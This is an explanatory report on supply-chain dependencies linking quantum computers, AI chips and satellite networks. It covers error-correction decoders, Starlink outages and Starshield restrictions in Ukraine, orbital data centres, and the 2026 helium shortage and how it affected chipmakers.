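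- Performance and scalability gaps exist where a component works in a laboratory but not yet in a large commercial machine. High-power lasers that must run continuously are one example. More factories would not help until research has improved the design.

Only the last category applies equally in every country. A Finnish analyst would not call Bluefors a foreign dependence, and a Chinese analyst would view lithium niobate differently.

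The authors also argue that federal money has gone to the wrong places. The government spent about $5.1 billion on quantum research between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, but less than 12% went to the budget category that covers enabling technologies such as lasers, refrigeration and manufacturing. The share spent on those technologies is probably even lower, because the category also includes unrelated work such as assessing cybersecurity risks. Some of the money for complete quantum computers does reach suppliers when developers buy parts. The authors consider this indirect support inadequate but do not estimate its size.

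Their example of what can go wrong is Vixar, a Minnesota company that was once the only American commercial supplier of a chip-sized laser for compact quantum clocks and sensors. The world bought about 50,000 a year, which roughly ten wafers could supply. The company now called ams OSRAM acquired Vixar in 2018 and later dropped the product, even though there was no shortage or breakdown. It could use the factory more profitably to serve larger markets such as facial recognition in smartphones, which needs hundreds of millions of lasers a year.

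Phones, not AI, drew Vixar away, and its lasers did not go into quantum computers. But the same thing could happen with AI, since CSIS notes that some laser and optics suppliers now focus on faster-growing AI markets. A quantum company could then lose a supplier to AI even if it shared no components with an AI chip.

Many of the same optical parts go into weapons and military sensors. High-power lasers, for instance, need isolators, which protect the laser from reflections by letting light through in only one direction. Isolators use crystals containing terbium, a rare-earth metal that China largely controls. A terbium shortage could therefore delay both atomic quantum computers and directed-energy weapons, which use lasers to damage targets. Vidal Bustamante and Burke recommend that the Pentagon pool the two sets of requirements to create a larger and steadier market for suppliers. Burke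 has a disclosed interest in this advice as chief product officer of Beacon Photonics, a start-up working on optical chips for quantum and other uses.

Other researchers also describe a scattered supply chain with some weak points. MIT CTL, a logistics research centre, mapped 160 companies and critical materials, then simulated disruptions. The network could absorb random losses, but losing a few highly connected firms weakened it significantly. Cho and Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in CyberScoop, conclude that "no single country dominates the supply chain". Leading-edge AI chips, by contrast, come overwhelmingly from Taiwan.

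### What quantum computers share with AI chips

The comparison below adds control electronics and software, which the CNAS study does not examine in depth. Much of the overlap with AI is in these two areas.

| Input | AI chips | Quantum computers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Essential at the leading edge | Occasionally used for spin qubits | Very small |
| Deposition, etching and inspection tools | Essential | Essential for most qubit and optical chips | Large |
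| Foundries | Mainly TSMC | Mostly specialist or research lines | Small |
| Packaging | Joins logic and memory | Joins qubit chips, wiring or optical materials | Skills more than factories |
| FPGAs | Minor role | Control qubits and often correct errors | Larger with defence and telecoms |
| GPUs | The main product | Simulation, design and some error correction | Real, but in small numbers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Essential | Inside GPUs and a few FPGAs | Indirect |
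| Thin-film lithium niobate | Optical links between servers | Switches and modulates light | Partial |
| Precision atomic lasers | Not needed | Essential for atoms and ions | None |
| Helium-3 | Not needed | Essential for superconducting and spin qubits | None |

Most quantum processors have little need for ASML's EUV machines, the tightest chokepoint for AI chips. Superconducting qubits are much larger than modern transistors, so older lithography can print them. But Intel used EUV to make Tunnel Falls, a spin-qubit chip it released in 2023, so spin qubits may come to depend on these machines too if they succeed commercially.

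Other factory equipment is more widely shared. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell tools that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers, and making quantum chips requires all three steps. In 2025 the Belgian research centre imec made both superconducting and spin qubits with industrial tools on 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips. Researchers often still prefer smaller wafers because experiments on them cost less.

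Quantum processors and AI chips can be made with the same kinds of tools but in different factories. IBM has its processors made at a public research complex in Albany, New York, and PsiQuantum, a photonic company, uses a customised line at GlobalFoundries. Quantum companies would find it hard to use a busy commercial fab even if it had the right machines, because unusual metals can contaminate ordinary chips and small orders interrupt production. If TSMC stopped work, these lines could keep making qubits, but the companies would struggle to replace the conventional chips that control them.

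Both industries also need electricity, though in very different amounts. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (2025) describes a 20-qubit superconducting quantum computer that draws at most 30 kilowatts, while one cabinet of the supercomputer next to it can draw about 300. Larger quantum computers will need more power, but today's machines add almost nothing to AI's demand on the grid.

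### Do GPU links make quantum computing depend on AI chips?

The decoder is the conventional processor that works out the errors in a quantum computer's qubits. It has to process rounds of measurements as fast as they arrive, or a backlog builds up and eventually stalls the computation. It also has to return a result quickly when the next operation depends on it.

NVQLink is Nvidia's design for giving this work to GPUs. Caldwell, Khazraee and colleagues (2025), most of them at Nvidia, describe it in *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors*. An FPGA in the qubit controller sends the measurements over ordinary Ethernet to a network card, which can write them directly into the GPU's memory. The GPU works out the correction and sends it back. The round trip took at most 3.96 microseconds in their test. The design keeps the FPGAs and adds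 GPUs.

They also estimated how much computing power an AI decoder would need. A neural network performs about two operations per parameter each time it runs. With 25 million parameters and a million rounds a second, that gives:

2 × 25 million × 1 million = 50 trillion operations a second for each logical qubit

A machine with 100 logical qubits would need 5,000 trillion operations a second, or 50,000 trillion with the paper's tenfold allowance for other tasks. About a dozen Nvidia B200 accelerators could supply that at their rated speeds, while an AI company may buy hundreds of thousands. By another estimate in the paper, a conventional decoding algorithm could serve 100 logical qubits with only 200 trillion operations a second, so most of the demand comes from the choice to use AI.

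Whether a quantum computer needs GPUs depends largely on its speed. Superconducting machines are the hardest case because they produce a round of error-correction measurements about every microsecond. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Jin, Yelin and Gu, 2026) describes a neural decoder that keeps up with this rate using one FPGA. It handles a logical qubit spread over 721 physical qubits and responds in about 20 microseconds. Google's AlphaQubit 2, which runs on AI accelerators, can take up to a millisecond. Accelerators process large batches efficiently but are less suited to returning a single result quickly.

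Trapped-ion machines take milliseconds per round, which leaves far more time for decoding. In *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU*, Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse (2026) used the processor of a MacBook Pro to decode errors in a simulated machine with 408 logical qubits. Decoding delays lengthened the calculation by less than 0.3% at a low error rate and less than 12% at a higher one. The researchers work for IonQ, which sells trapped-ion computers, and have not yet tested the decoder on a real machine of that size.

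Quantinuum uses an Nvidia GPU with its Helios machine. *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (Tang, Alavisamani and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own figures for decoding, which typically takes 67 microseconds against a limit of 2,000. Because the limit is about thirty times the typical decoding time, Quantinuum could probably use a much slower chip.

GPUs are nevertheless convenient. Researchers keep inventing new error-correcting codes, and a GPU can switch to a new decoder with a software update, as *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) points out. Engineers can also combine processors. *Python in the front, party in the Backline* (2026) proposes that an FPGA handle nearly all errors and pass the rare difficult ones to a CPU, a GPU or another FPGA.

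NVQLink therefore does not make quantum computing dependent on AI accelerators today. It could create a weaker dependence if companies write their control programs in Nvidia's CUDA-Q software and those programs later prove expensive to move. Nobody has yet run error correction on a real machine with hundreds of logical qubits and millions of operations, so the needs of large machines remain uncertain.

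Quantum computers depend on conventional chips, some of which TSMC makes. The FPGA that Jin and colleagues used belongs to AMD's Versal family, which TSMC makes on a 7-nanometre process several generations behind the leading edge. The MacBook processor in IonQ's test is a 3-nanometre chip, although a server with a larger number of older processors could probably do the same work. Tang and colleagues describe a simple decoder on a 22-nanometre chip, which many foundries could make, but it is slower and has been tested only on its own. With enough time, a company could therefore design a system that doesn't need the newest chips, but one that suddenly lost its FPGAs would have to rebuild its control system.

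GPUs are harder to avoid during development. Engineers use them to train neural decoders and to simulate quantum circuits. Each extra qubit doubles the memory a full simulation needs, so thirty qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU, while fifty take about 18 million gigabytes. Losing access to GPUs would slow the design of new quantum computers but would not stop existing ones from working.

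### Does AI depend on quantum computing?

No major AI developer is known to need a quantum computer to train or run its models. Training requires enormous amounts of data, which quantum computers load slowly, and current quantum computers have too few reliable qubits to compete with GPUs. A future quantum computer might produce chemical data for AI models to learn from, or help design better materials for chips. AI developers would benefit from either, but would depend on quantum computers only if nothing else could do the job.

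The USCC expects quantum computers and sensors to multiply what AI can do in fields such as drug development. Like Rodríguez's prediction about quantum computing and AI, this is a forecast that the technologies will converge, not evidence that they depend on each other now. Quantum computers may eventually break the encryption that AI companies use, but that would make them a threat to AI rather than a technology it depends on.

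So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than quantum computing has helped AI. Jin and colleagues estimate that the usual fast decoder would need 1,921 physical qubits per logical qubit to match the accuracy their neural network achieves with 721. If this saving holds on real machines, AI could make large quantum computers considerably cheaper. Companies can correct errors without AI, but they need more qubits or slower decoding.

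Data centres already rely on an older quantum technology, the caesium atomic clock, to help keep time. So do telecommunications networks and some of the ground equipment that supports GPS. Vidal Bustamante and Burke list Russia and China as key suppliers of the caesium.

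## How are satellite communications tied to chips, AI and timing?

Phone networks, power grids and data centres keep time using signals from navigation satellites, which carry atomic clocks. Communications satellites are separate spacecraft. They need chips, but mostly not the kinds that AI companies are short of, and neither of the two most serious recent interruptions to Starlink involved a parts shortage.

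### The path of a message

A Starlink user's message starts at the terminal, a flat panel containing a phased array. This is a grid of hundreds of small antennas that transmit the same signal with slightly different delays. The waves add up in one direction and largely cancel in the others, so the panel can follow a moving satellite while standing still. Engineers express the delay as a fraction of a full 360° wave:

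shift between neighbouring antennas = 360° × (spacing ÷ wavelength) × sin(angle of tilt)

When antennas are half a wavelength apart, tilting the beam by 30° requires a phase shift of 360° × 0.5 × sin 30° = 90° between neighboring antennas. Beamforming chips behind the antennas apply these shifts and update them as the satellite crosses the sky.

The satellite, about 550 kilometres up, receives the signal roughly two milliseconds later. It amplifies the signal, moves it to another frequency and sends it down to a ground station, or passes it by laser to another satellite if no station is in range. The ground station feeds the message into fibre-optic cables. The operator's core network, which is software running on ordinary computers, checks that the terminal is allowed to connect and routes the message to the internet.

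### Where the parts come from

In orbit, charged particles can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or slowly damage a chip. Satellite builders have traditionally dealt with this by buying chips hardened against radiation, which a few companies make in small numbers and test for years. BAE Systems' RAD750, the main processor on NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance Mars rovers, is based on a design from the 1990s, and its circuit features are dozens of times larger than those of an AI chip.

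The cheaper way is to fly ordinary chips and expect errors. Three processors can do the same calculation and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least two of them fail together. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of a wrong majority is:

3p² − 2p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, that is about 3 in a million. Operators of large low-orbit networks favour ordinary electronics because their satellites fly below most of the Earth's radiation belts and need to last only about five years.

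Power amplifiers come from a different branch of the chip industry. Many use gallium nitride, which withstands higher voltages and temperatures than silicon. Specialist fabs make them with features of roughly 100 nanometres or more, and also supply parts for military radar and phone masts. The most efficient satellite solar cells stack several light-absorbing layers on a germanium wafer and convert about 30% of sunlight to electricity. Starlink reportedly uses larger panels of cheaper silicon cells, so a germanium shortage would hurt builders of traditional satellites far more than SpaceX. China restricts exports of both gallium and germanium.

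| Part | Typical source | Overlap with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Beamforming chips | Older silicon or silicon-germanium lines | Small |
| Gallium amplifiers | Specialist fabs | Small |
| Hardened processors | Older lines, small batches | Small |
| Space-grade FPGAs | Various, including TSMC's 7-nanometre lines | Same foundry, different lines |
| Working memory | The main DRAM makers | Large |
| Solar cells | Specialist or ordinary solar factories | None |

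A shortage of capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines would not affect most satellite production. AI demand is most likely to affect satellite communications through memory, because terminals and spacecraft use DRAM, and DRAM makers now give much of their wafer capacity to AI. Each terminal needs little DRAM, so the first effect would probably be a higher price.

Satellites may share more of their chip supply with quantum computers than with AI accelerators. AMD sells a space-grade version of its 7-nanometre Versal FPGA, and Jin and colleagues used a chip from the same family to correct quantum errors. If TSMC's 7-nanometre lines stopped, satellite builders and quantum companies could both lose a component that takes a long time to replace. Nvidia's newest accelerators would be unaffected because they are made on other lines.

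A custom chip can create a shared weakness within a network. Amazon designed one, called Prometheus, for its terminals, satellites and ground stations. Sharing one chip saves design work, but a serious flaw or the loss of its production line would affect all three.

### Getting into orbit

Launch is probably a tighter chokepoint than any of these components. In recent years SpaceX has put more mass into orbit than all other launch providers combined, and some of its customers compete with its own Starlink network. OneWeb, a low-orbit network now owned by the French company Eutelsat, used to launch its satellites on Russian rockets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian space agency demanded that the British government sell its stake in OneWeb. The government refused, and OneWeb suspended its launches from Baikonur, the Russian-run site in Kazakhstan. The company lost access to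 36 satellites waiting there and switched to Indian and SpaceX rockets.

Amazon has also bought launches from SpaceX. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) reports that a rocket failed to deliver 40 of Amazon's internet satellites to orbit on 15 November 2026. Outages at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration disrupted email and flights the same week. The incidents were unrelated, so an analyst would have been wrong to infer a common cause from their timing.

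China has the same bottleneck. The chief designer of a private Chinese rocket said in *Chinese private rocket launches 18 satellites, boosting low-orbit internet constellation* (Deng, 2026) that the country is now deploying its networks intensively and needs many launches. Many rockets also need helium to pressurize their fuel tanks.

### Who depends on satellite time?

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Correcting for that error gives even a cheap receiver the time to well within a microsecond.

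Many 5G phone networks alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequency. Base stations have to switch within about 1.5 microseconds of a common time, or they interfere with their neighbours. Grid operators use satellite time to compare the alternating current at distant points. On a 60-hertz grid, a clock error of 46 microseconds shifts the measurement by one degree. Losing these measurements makes faults harder to see but doesn't interrupt the power supply.

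Data centres differ in how much they depend on satellite timing. Google's Spanner database uses GPS receivers and atomic clocks to put transactions in order, and when the possible error in its clocks grows, it waits longer before confirming each transaction. Training an AI model doesn't need satellite time, because the GPUs coordinate by exchanging messages over their own network. An AI data centre may still use GPS for its logs and security systems, and it relies on a power grid and telecoms networks that also use GPS.

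Backup clocks take over when the signal disappears. A clock that runs slightly fast or slow builds up an error in proportion to the time that passes:

time error = fractional frequency error × time since the last correction

The table shows how long three kinds of clock would stay within 1.5 microseconds, using round numbers for their errors. Real clocks also drift with age and temperature.

| Backup clock | Assumed frequency error | Time until 1.5 microseconds off |
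|---|---|---|
| Good quartz | 1 part in 10 billion | About 4 hours |
| Rubidium | 1 part in 100 billion | About 42 hours |
| Caesium | 1 part in 2 trillion | About 5 weeks |

A phone company with quartz clocks at every mast could therefore have trouble on the first day, while one that distributes time from caesium clocks over fibre could carry on for weeks. Either backup works only if the receiver detects the fault. In January 2016 some GPS satellites broadcast time data that was wrong by about 13 microseconds, and telecoms equipment in several countries raised alarms for hours. A simple backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would not have started, because the satellites kept transmitting.

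Timing depends on navigation satellites such as GPS, which would still work if every Starlink satellite failed. The two kinds of satellite share some dangers, including solar storms and anti-satellite weapons. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard comparison of 25 countries, describes the United States as the leader in space but "asymmetrically vulnerable" there, because its armed forces and economy rely so heavily on satellites while China and Russia are fielding anti-satellite weapons.

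### Military AI and satellite links

Military AI systems that combine drone video, satellite images and reports from troops often run in data centres far from the fighting. They need links to receive data and send back results, and these often go through satellites when the battlefield has no working cables or phone masts. If the link failed, the model would be running on old information.

AI on the drone itself can reduce this need, depending on the drone's design. A drone that recognises its target from its own camera can finish an attack after losing contact, although operators may still need a link to launch it in the right direction and approve the strike. Some Ukrainian drones use satellite terminals for onboard guidance, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Ukrainian commanders lost drones when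 those terminals stopped working properly in October 2026, but the published accounts do not distinguish AI-guided drones from remotely piloted ones.

### Dependence on one operator

SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites and Eutelsat's OneWeb has just over 600, according to *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026). Starlink announced in the summer that it had 12 million customers in more than 160 countries and territories. The gap in coverage is smaller than the satellite counts suggest, because OneWeb's satellites fly about twice as high and each covers more ground, but Starlink can carry far more traffic.

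On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed for about two and a half hours. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed software services that run the core network. The outage reached combat zones in Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Global Starlink outage affects Ukrainian soldiers on the frontlines* reports that the military relies on Starlink along the entire front. Hospitals and schools also use it because the war has damaged other networks.

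Having thousands of satellites did not protect customers that day, because all the traffic depended on the same software. A large constellation protects well against the loss of individual spacecraft, since a neighbour can take over, but this was a common-cause failure within one company. Customers could have stayed connected only if they had another way to communicate.

The interruption of October 2026 lasted much longer and was deliberate. It affected Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink for government customers, which uses the same satellites. Ukrainian officials said in mid-October that terminals had stopped working on fast-moving objects. By 15 October they worked again, but only up to 160 kilometres an hour. An ordinary Shahed, the attack drone Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, flies at around 180, and the jet-powered version is much faster, so an interceptor limited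 to 160 could not catch either. President Zelensky said Ukraine had failed to stop a number of jet-powered Shaheds as a result. On 24 October the defence minister reported stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026).

Nobody has admitted giving the order. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that it came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave it. Musk first said that the American military and the president decide any limits. He later said that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using a civilian service for offensive drone strikes. *Musk Claims Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Serhii Sternenko, a former Ukrainian adviser, called this technically impossible,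 because a terminal works on the move only if it is on a special list and connected to Starshield. President Trump denied making the decision, and his secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved.

Ukraine could not overrule the order, whether it came from SpaceX or the US government, so the source matters less to a customer than it might seem. A Reuters report cited by Yildirim also found that both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked SpaceX to switch Starlink on or off in various countries. An inspection of the satellites, terminals and spare parts would have found nothing wrong, because the dependency was on other people's decisions. Petit and Lewis call this a logical dependency and found that most assessments leave it out.

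Ukraine may also have lost missile warnings for the same reason. The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) reports that Zelensky said Ukraine's partners had given no warning of Russian ballistic missiles for two nights running. The United States detects launches with a separate set of infrared satellites, and Europe has no equivalent. Trump said the United States was still sharing intelligence, and the cause remained unclear. Even so, two satellite systems that share no parts can fail together if one government controls both.

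### How good are the alternatives?

Ukraine could not easily switch from Starlink to Eutelsat's OneWeb. Christian von der Ropp, a satellite consultant quoted in The Straits Times, said OneWeb's terminals are too heavy, bulky and power-hungry for much front-line use, and its capacity is limited. Starlink terminals use proprietary technology and cannot connect to another network, so Ukraine would have to replace thousands of them. Eutelsat's chief executive says its service does work for drones, and that the board, not one person, would decide whether to cut off a country. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and Eutelsat's shares rose sharply after the restrictions became public. Even so, requiring a board decision does protect customers from an owner acting on impulse, though it protects them much less from a government.

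In August 2026 the European Commission and its contractors agreed to enlarge IRIS², the European Union's own network, by 66 satellites to 348. Of these, 330 will fly in low orbit and 18 higher up. ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026) gives 2029 as the target for the first launches, with services starting gradually from then. The extra satellites should raise secure government capacity within the EU by 60% over the earlier design. Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites* puts the cost at €15.6 billion. IRIS² will have about 3% as many satellites as Starlink has now, which may be enough for governments and armed forces but could not serve Starlink's millions of customers.

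Smaller projects could be ready sooner. The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia have agreed with Ukraine's defence ministry to explore a national system, and ICEYE expects its first satellites in 2028. Canada is backing Telesat's Lightspeed network with a CA$2.3 billion contract, and *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) presents the network as another option for Ukraine. Germany is developing its own military network.

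China is building two large satellite networks. On 3 November 2026 a private rocket carried 18 satellites for Qianfan, the 21st batch for the polar part of that network. On 20 November a Long March 8A launched the 30th group for the state's own low-orbit internet network, according to *我国成功发射卫星互联网低轨30组卫星* (陈, 2026), a report from the official Xinhua agency. If every Qianfan polar batch had 18 satellites, that part of the network would have received 378, a small fraction of the number in Starlink. A country that fears being cut off by Washington could use a Chinese service to avoid depending on SpaceX, but Beijing could presumably cut it off as well.

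A second satellite network protects customers from one operator's software failures and political decisions, but it helps less with a shortage of amplifiers or launches because competing operators share many suppliers. Customers also have to buy and test terminals for the second network before they need them.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computers on satellites to use the plentiful sunlight and avoid waiting for a grid connection. The satellites launched so far have little computing power. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip, which ran an AI model from Google and trained a very small model. Six months earlier, China had launched 12 computing satellites with a reported combined speed of 5,000 trillion operations a second, only slightly more than a single Nvidia B200 chip on the ground.

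The announced machines are far bigger. SpaceX plans to launch its first Starmind satellite in late 2027 with a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026). *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since presented the hardware, called Kyber Galaxy, which packs 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a third of their normal size. The hardware would travel on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Experts doubt the plan, according to *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data* (Dent, 2026).

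Heat is one reason for the doubts. A computer in space has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it has to lose all of it as infrared radiation:

power radiated = ε × σ × area × T⁴

Here ε is the quality of the surface (about 0.9 for a good radiator), σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T is the temperature in kelvin. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks draw more than 100 kilowatts on the ground. To lose 100 kilowatts at 27°C, a flat panel radiating from both sides needs about 120 square metres, before counting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. At 77°C it needs about 65, but the chips have to run hotter than the panel. Supplying the power takes another 245 square metres of the best solar cells in constant sunlight.

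None of this is impossible, but doing it at scale would take a very large number of satellites. At 100 kilowatts each, it would take 19,000 satellites to match the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is more than the whole Starlink fleet, and each satellite would be much larger than a Starlink. Open Magazine also lists radiation, limited bandwidth, difficult repairs and launch costs as obstacles. The most plausible early use is analysing satellite images in orbit and sending down only the results, which saves bandwidth and needs few satellites.

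If the plans succeed, AI companies will need less power from local grids but will rely on rockets, solar cells and laser links between satellites. They will still need the same 3-nanometre logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and probably more of each, because a failed GPU in orbit would be hard to replace. A stoppage at TSMC would barely affect satellite production today, but it would delay satellites that carry AI hardware.

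SpaceX already rents out computing on the ground, and its AI business overtook Starlink in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026). With Starmind, it would build the satellites, launch them, carry their data and sell the computing. A grounded Starship could then delay both new AI capacity and new communications satellites.

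## What did the 2026 helium shortage show?

Rockets, chip factories and many quantum computers all use helium, and in March 2026 a war stopped about a third of the world's supply. Spot prices eventually tripled. Chipmakers had helium in storage, found other suppliers and could outbid nearly everyone else, so their factories apparently kept running. Much less is known about how the shortage affected rocket companies and quantum laboratories.

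### What helium does

Radioactive decay produces helium underground over millions of years, and a few natural gas fields trap enough of it to be worth separating. Because helium is a by-product, producers cannot easily make more without processing more gas, and they lose a plant's helium output when the plant stops running.

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas cuts circuits into the wafer and heats it. Heat escapes slowly in the near-vacuum inside the etching machines, so they blow a little helium between the wafer and the cooled plate beneath it. Helium carries heat about six times as well as nitrogen and does not react with the wafer. Fabs also use it to carry other chemicals into machines and to find leaks, because its small atoms pass through gaps that would stop most gases. An executive of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor,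 quoted in CFi.CN's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), said that 40% to 50% of the machines in a fab use helium.

Hydrogen carries heat slightly better than helium, but it burns easily and can react with materials on the wafer. Neon is as inert as helium but far too scarce. The world produced about 0.8 million cubic metres of neon in 2025 and 190 million of helium, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) summary *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026).

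Launch crews use helium to flush air and fuel vapour out of a rocket's tanks and pipes. Many rockets also carry it to keep the tanks under pressure as the engines drain them. Helium suits these jobs because it stays a gas next to very cold propellants, whereas liquid hydrogen, at about −253°C, is cold enough to freeze nitrogen solid. Engineers can design rockets to need less helium. SpaceX's Starship, for example, mainly pressurises its tanks with vapour from its own propellants.

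Helium boils at −269°C, lower than any other substance, and Goodin notes that nothing can replace it for cooling below about −256°C. Hospital scanners and many physics laboratories use liquid helium. The pulse-tube coolers in quantum computers circulate a sealed supply of helium gas, so they need more only when engineers fill or repair them. Older laboratory refrigerators let the liquid boil away, so they need regular deliveries unless the laboratory captures the gas. Helium-3 comes from a separate source, which the war did not affect.

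### From the strikes to the autumn

Qatar separates its helium at Ras Laffan, an industrial city with the world's largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Iran attacked Ras Laffan and a second site, Mesaieed, and the state company QatarEnergy stopped production on 2 March, as Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026) reports. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf.

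Asian buyers did not feel the loss at once, because containers of helium that had left Qatar before the war were still on their way in March. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, explains that Qatar ships helium as a liquid in insulated containers, which cost about $1 million each. After 35 to 48 days, the liquid warms up and the gas escapes through safety valves. About 200 other containers were stuck in the Middle East, and suppliers elsewhere had few spare ones to fill.

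On 18 and 19 March, missiles hit Ras Laffan again. They disabled two of Qatar's 14 LNG production lines, and the head of QatarEnergy said repairs might take three to five years, according to the petroleum engineering journal JPT. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April. Russia, another large producer, restricted its helium exports the same month.

By late June Qatar was sending empty tankers back through the strait to collect LNG. On 7 July an attack hit one of its tankers there, and the next Qatari shipment did not get through until the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026).

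Three days after the tanker attack, China banned helium exports, effective immediately. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), said that China was a major importer and needed to protect domestic supply. Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026) reports that China imports more than 85% of its helium and that the ministry gave no end date for the ban. China had already begun planning a helium reserve in June. Li (2026), in *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*, attributes rising Chinese demand to chipmaking, commercial rocket launches and medical imaging.

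The ban probably had little effect on the world's total helium supply. China produces about 3 million cubic metres a year, less than 2% of world output, so the ban mainly stopped traders from reselling imported gas. This affected neighbours who had bought from those traders. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

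Qatar's LNG exports recovered slowly. In September, Qatar extended its suspension of some LNG contracts into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). By 10 November, loadings had reached about half their pre-war level (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026). *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (Rahman, 2026) gives a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for all of November, some of it on ships that switched off their tracking signals.

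Helium production has also partly restarted, and it may have recovered at a similar rate to LNG production because both use the same gas. Exports are harder to judge because LNG carriers can wait for a safe moment to cross the strait, but a helium container loses its cargo if it waits too long. At the start of December, Qatar was supplying some helium again, but far less than normal.

### What the published percentages measure

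Reports on the shortage put the loss of helium at either 30% or 14%, and both figures are correct. The 30% is Qatar's entire share of world production, which stopped in March. By Goodin's figures, Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, or 33%. That is about 5.2 million cubic metres a month, the amount *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) gives for the early loss. In November, when Qatar was producing again, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still described about 30% of world supply as cut off.

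The 14% loss in Qatar's helium exports covers only the lasting damage from the March missile strikes. The figure comes from an interview with the head of QatarEnergy in Zawya's *Iran attack wipes out 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity*. *Helium under pressure* (Kgasago, 2026), an article for the Qatar Financial Centre, converts it to 309.54 million cubic feet a year, or about 9 million cubic metres. This is less than 5% of world output.

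The difference matters because the market had a surplus before the war. The credit-rating company Moody's estimated world supply in 2025 at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at 170 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI economy runs on helium*. Subtracting the various losses gives a rough balance for a full year:

| Situation | Supply (million m³ a year) | Compared with 2025 demand |
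|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 184 | +14 |
| All Qatari helium lost | 121 | −49 |
| Half of it lost | about 152 | −18 |
| Only the damaged equipment lost | about 175 | +5 |

If the strait had stayed open and Qatar had lost only the damaged equipment, the world would still have had slightly more helium than it used in 2025. The shutdown and the closed strait caused the shortage. Supply could therefore recover well before QatarEnergy finishes its repairs, although demand from chipmakers and launch companies has probably grown since 2025.

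The figures for Taiwan are harder to compare. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Rare gases include helium, neon, krypton and xenon, so the share for helium alone may differ. A figure of 69% also circulates without a clear source, and could refer to helium alone or to an earlier year. On either figure, Taiwan relied on Qatar at least as heavily as South Korea, whose share was about 65%.

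### What the shortage cost

The spot price of helium doubled within three weeks, according to a consultant quoted by Chan. A blog post by realpriceofrisk, in *Helium*, puts the rise by late March at only 20% to 50%. Such differences are unsurprising because spot sales normally make up about 2% of the market and most buyers have long-term contracts. By October the spot price had tripled, and CFi.CN reports trades at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. The USGS base price for 2025 was about $330, before surcharges and transport.

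Contract customers also paid more, though probably not three times as much. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

There is little sign of lost chip production. In June, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) reported that TSMC expected no significant impact and that two large European chipmakers, Infineon and STMicroelectronics, had seen none. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) found no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. A chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

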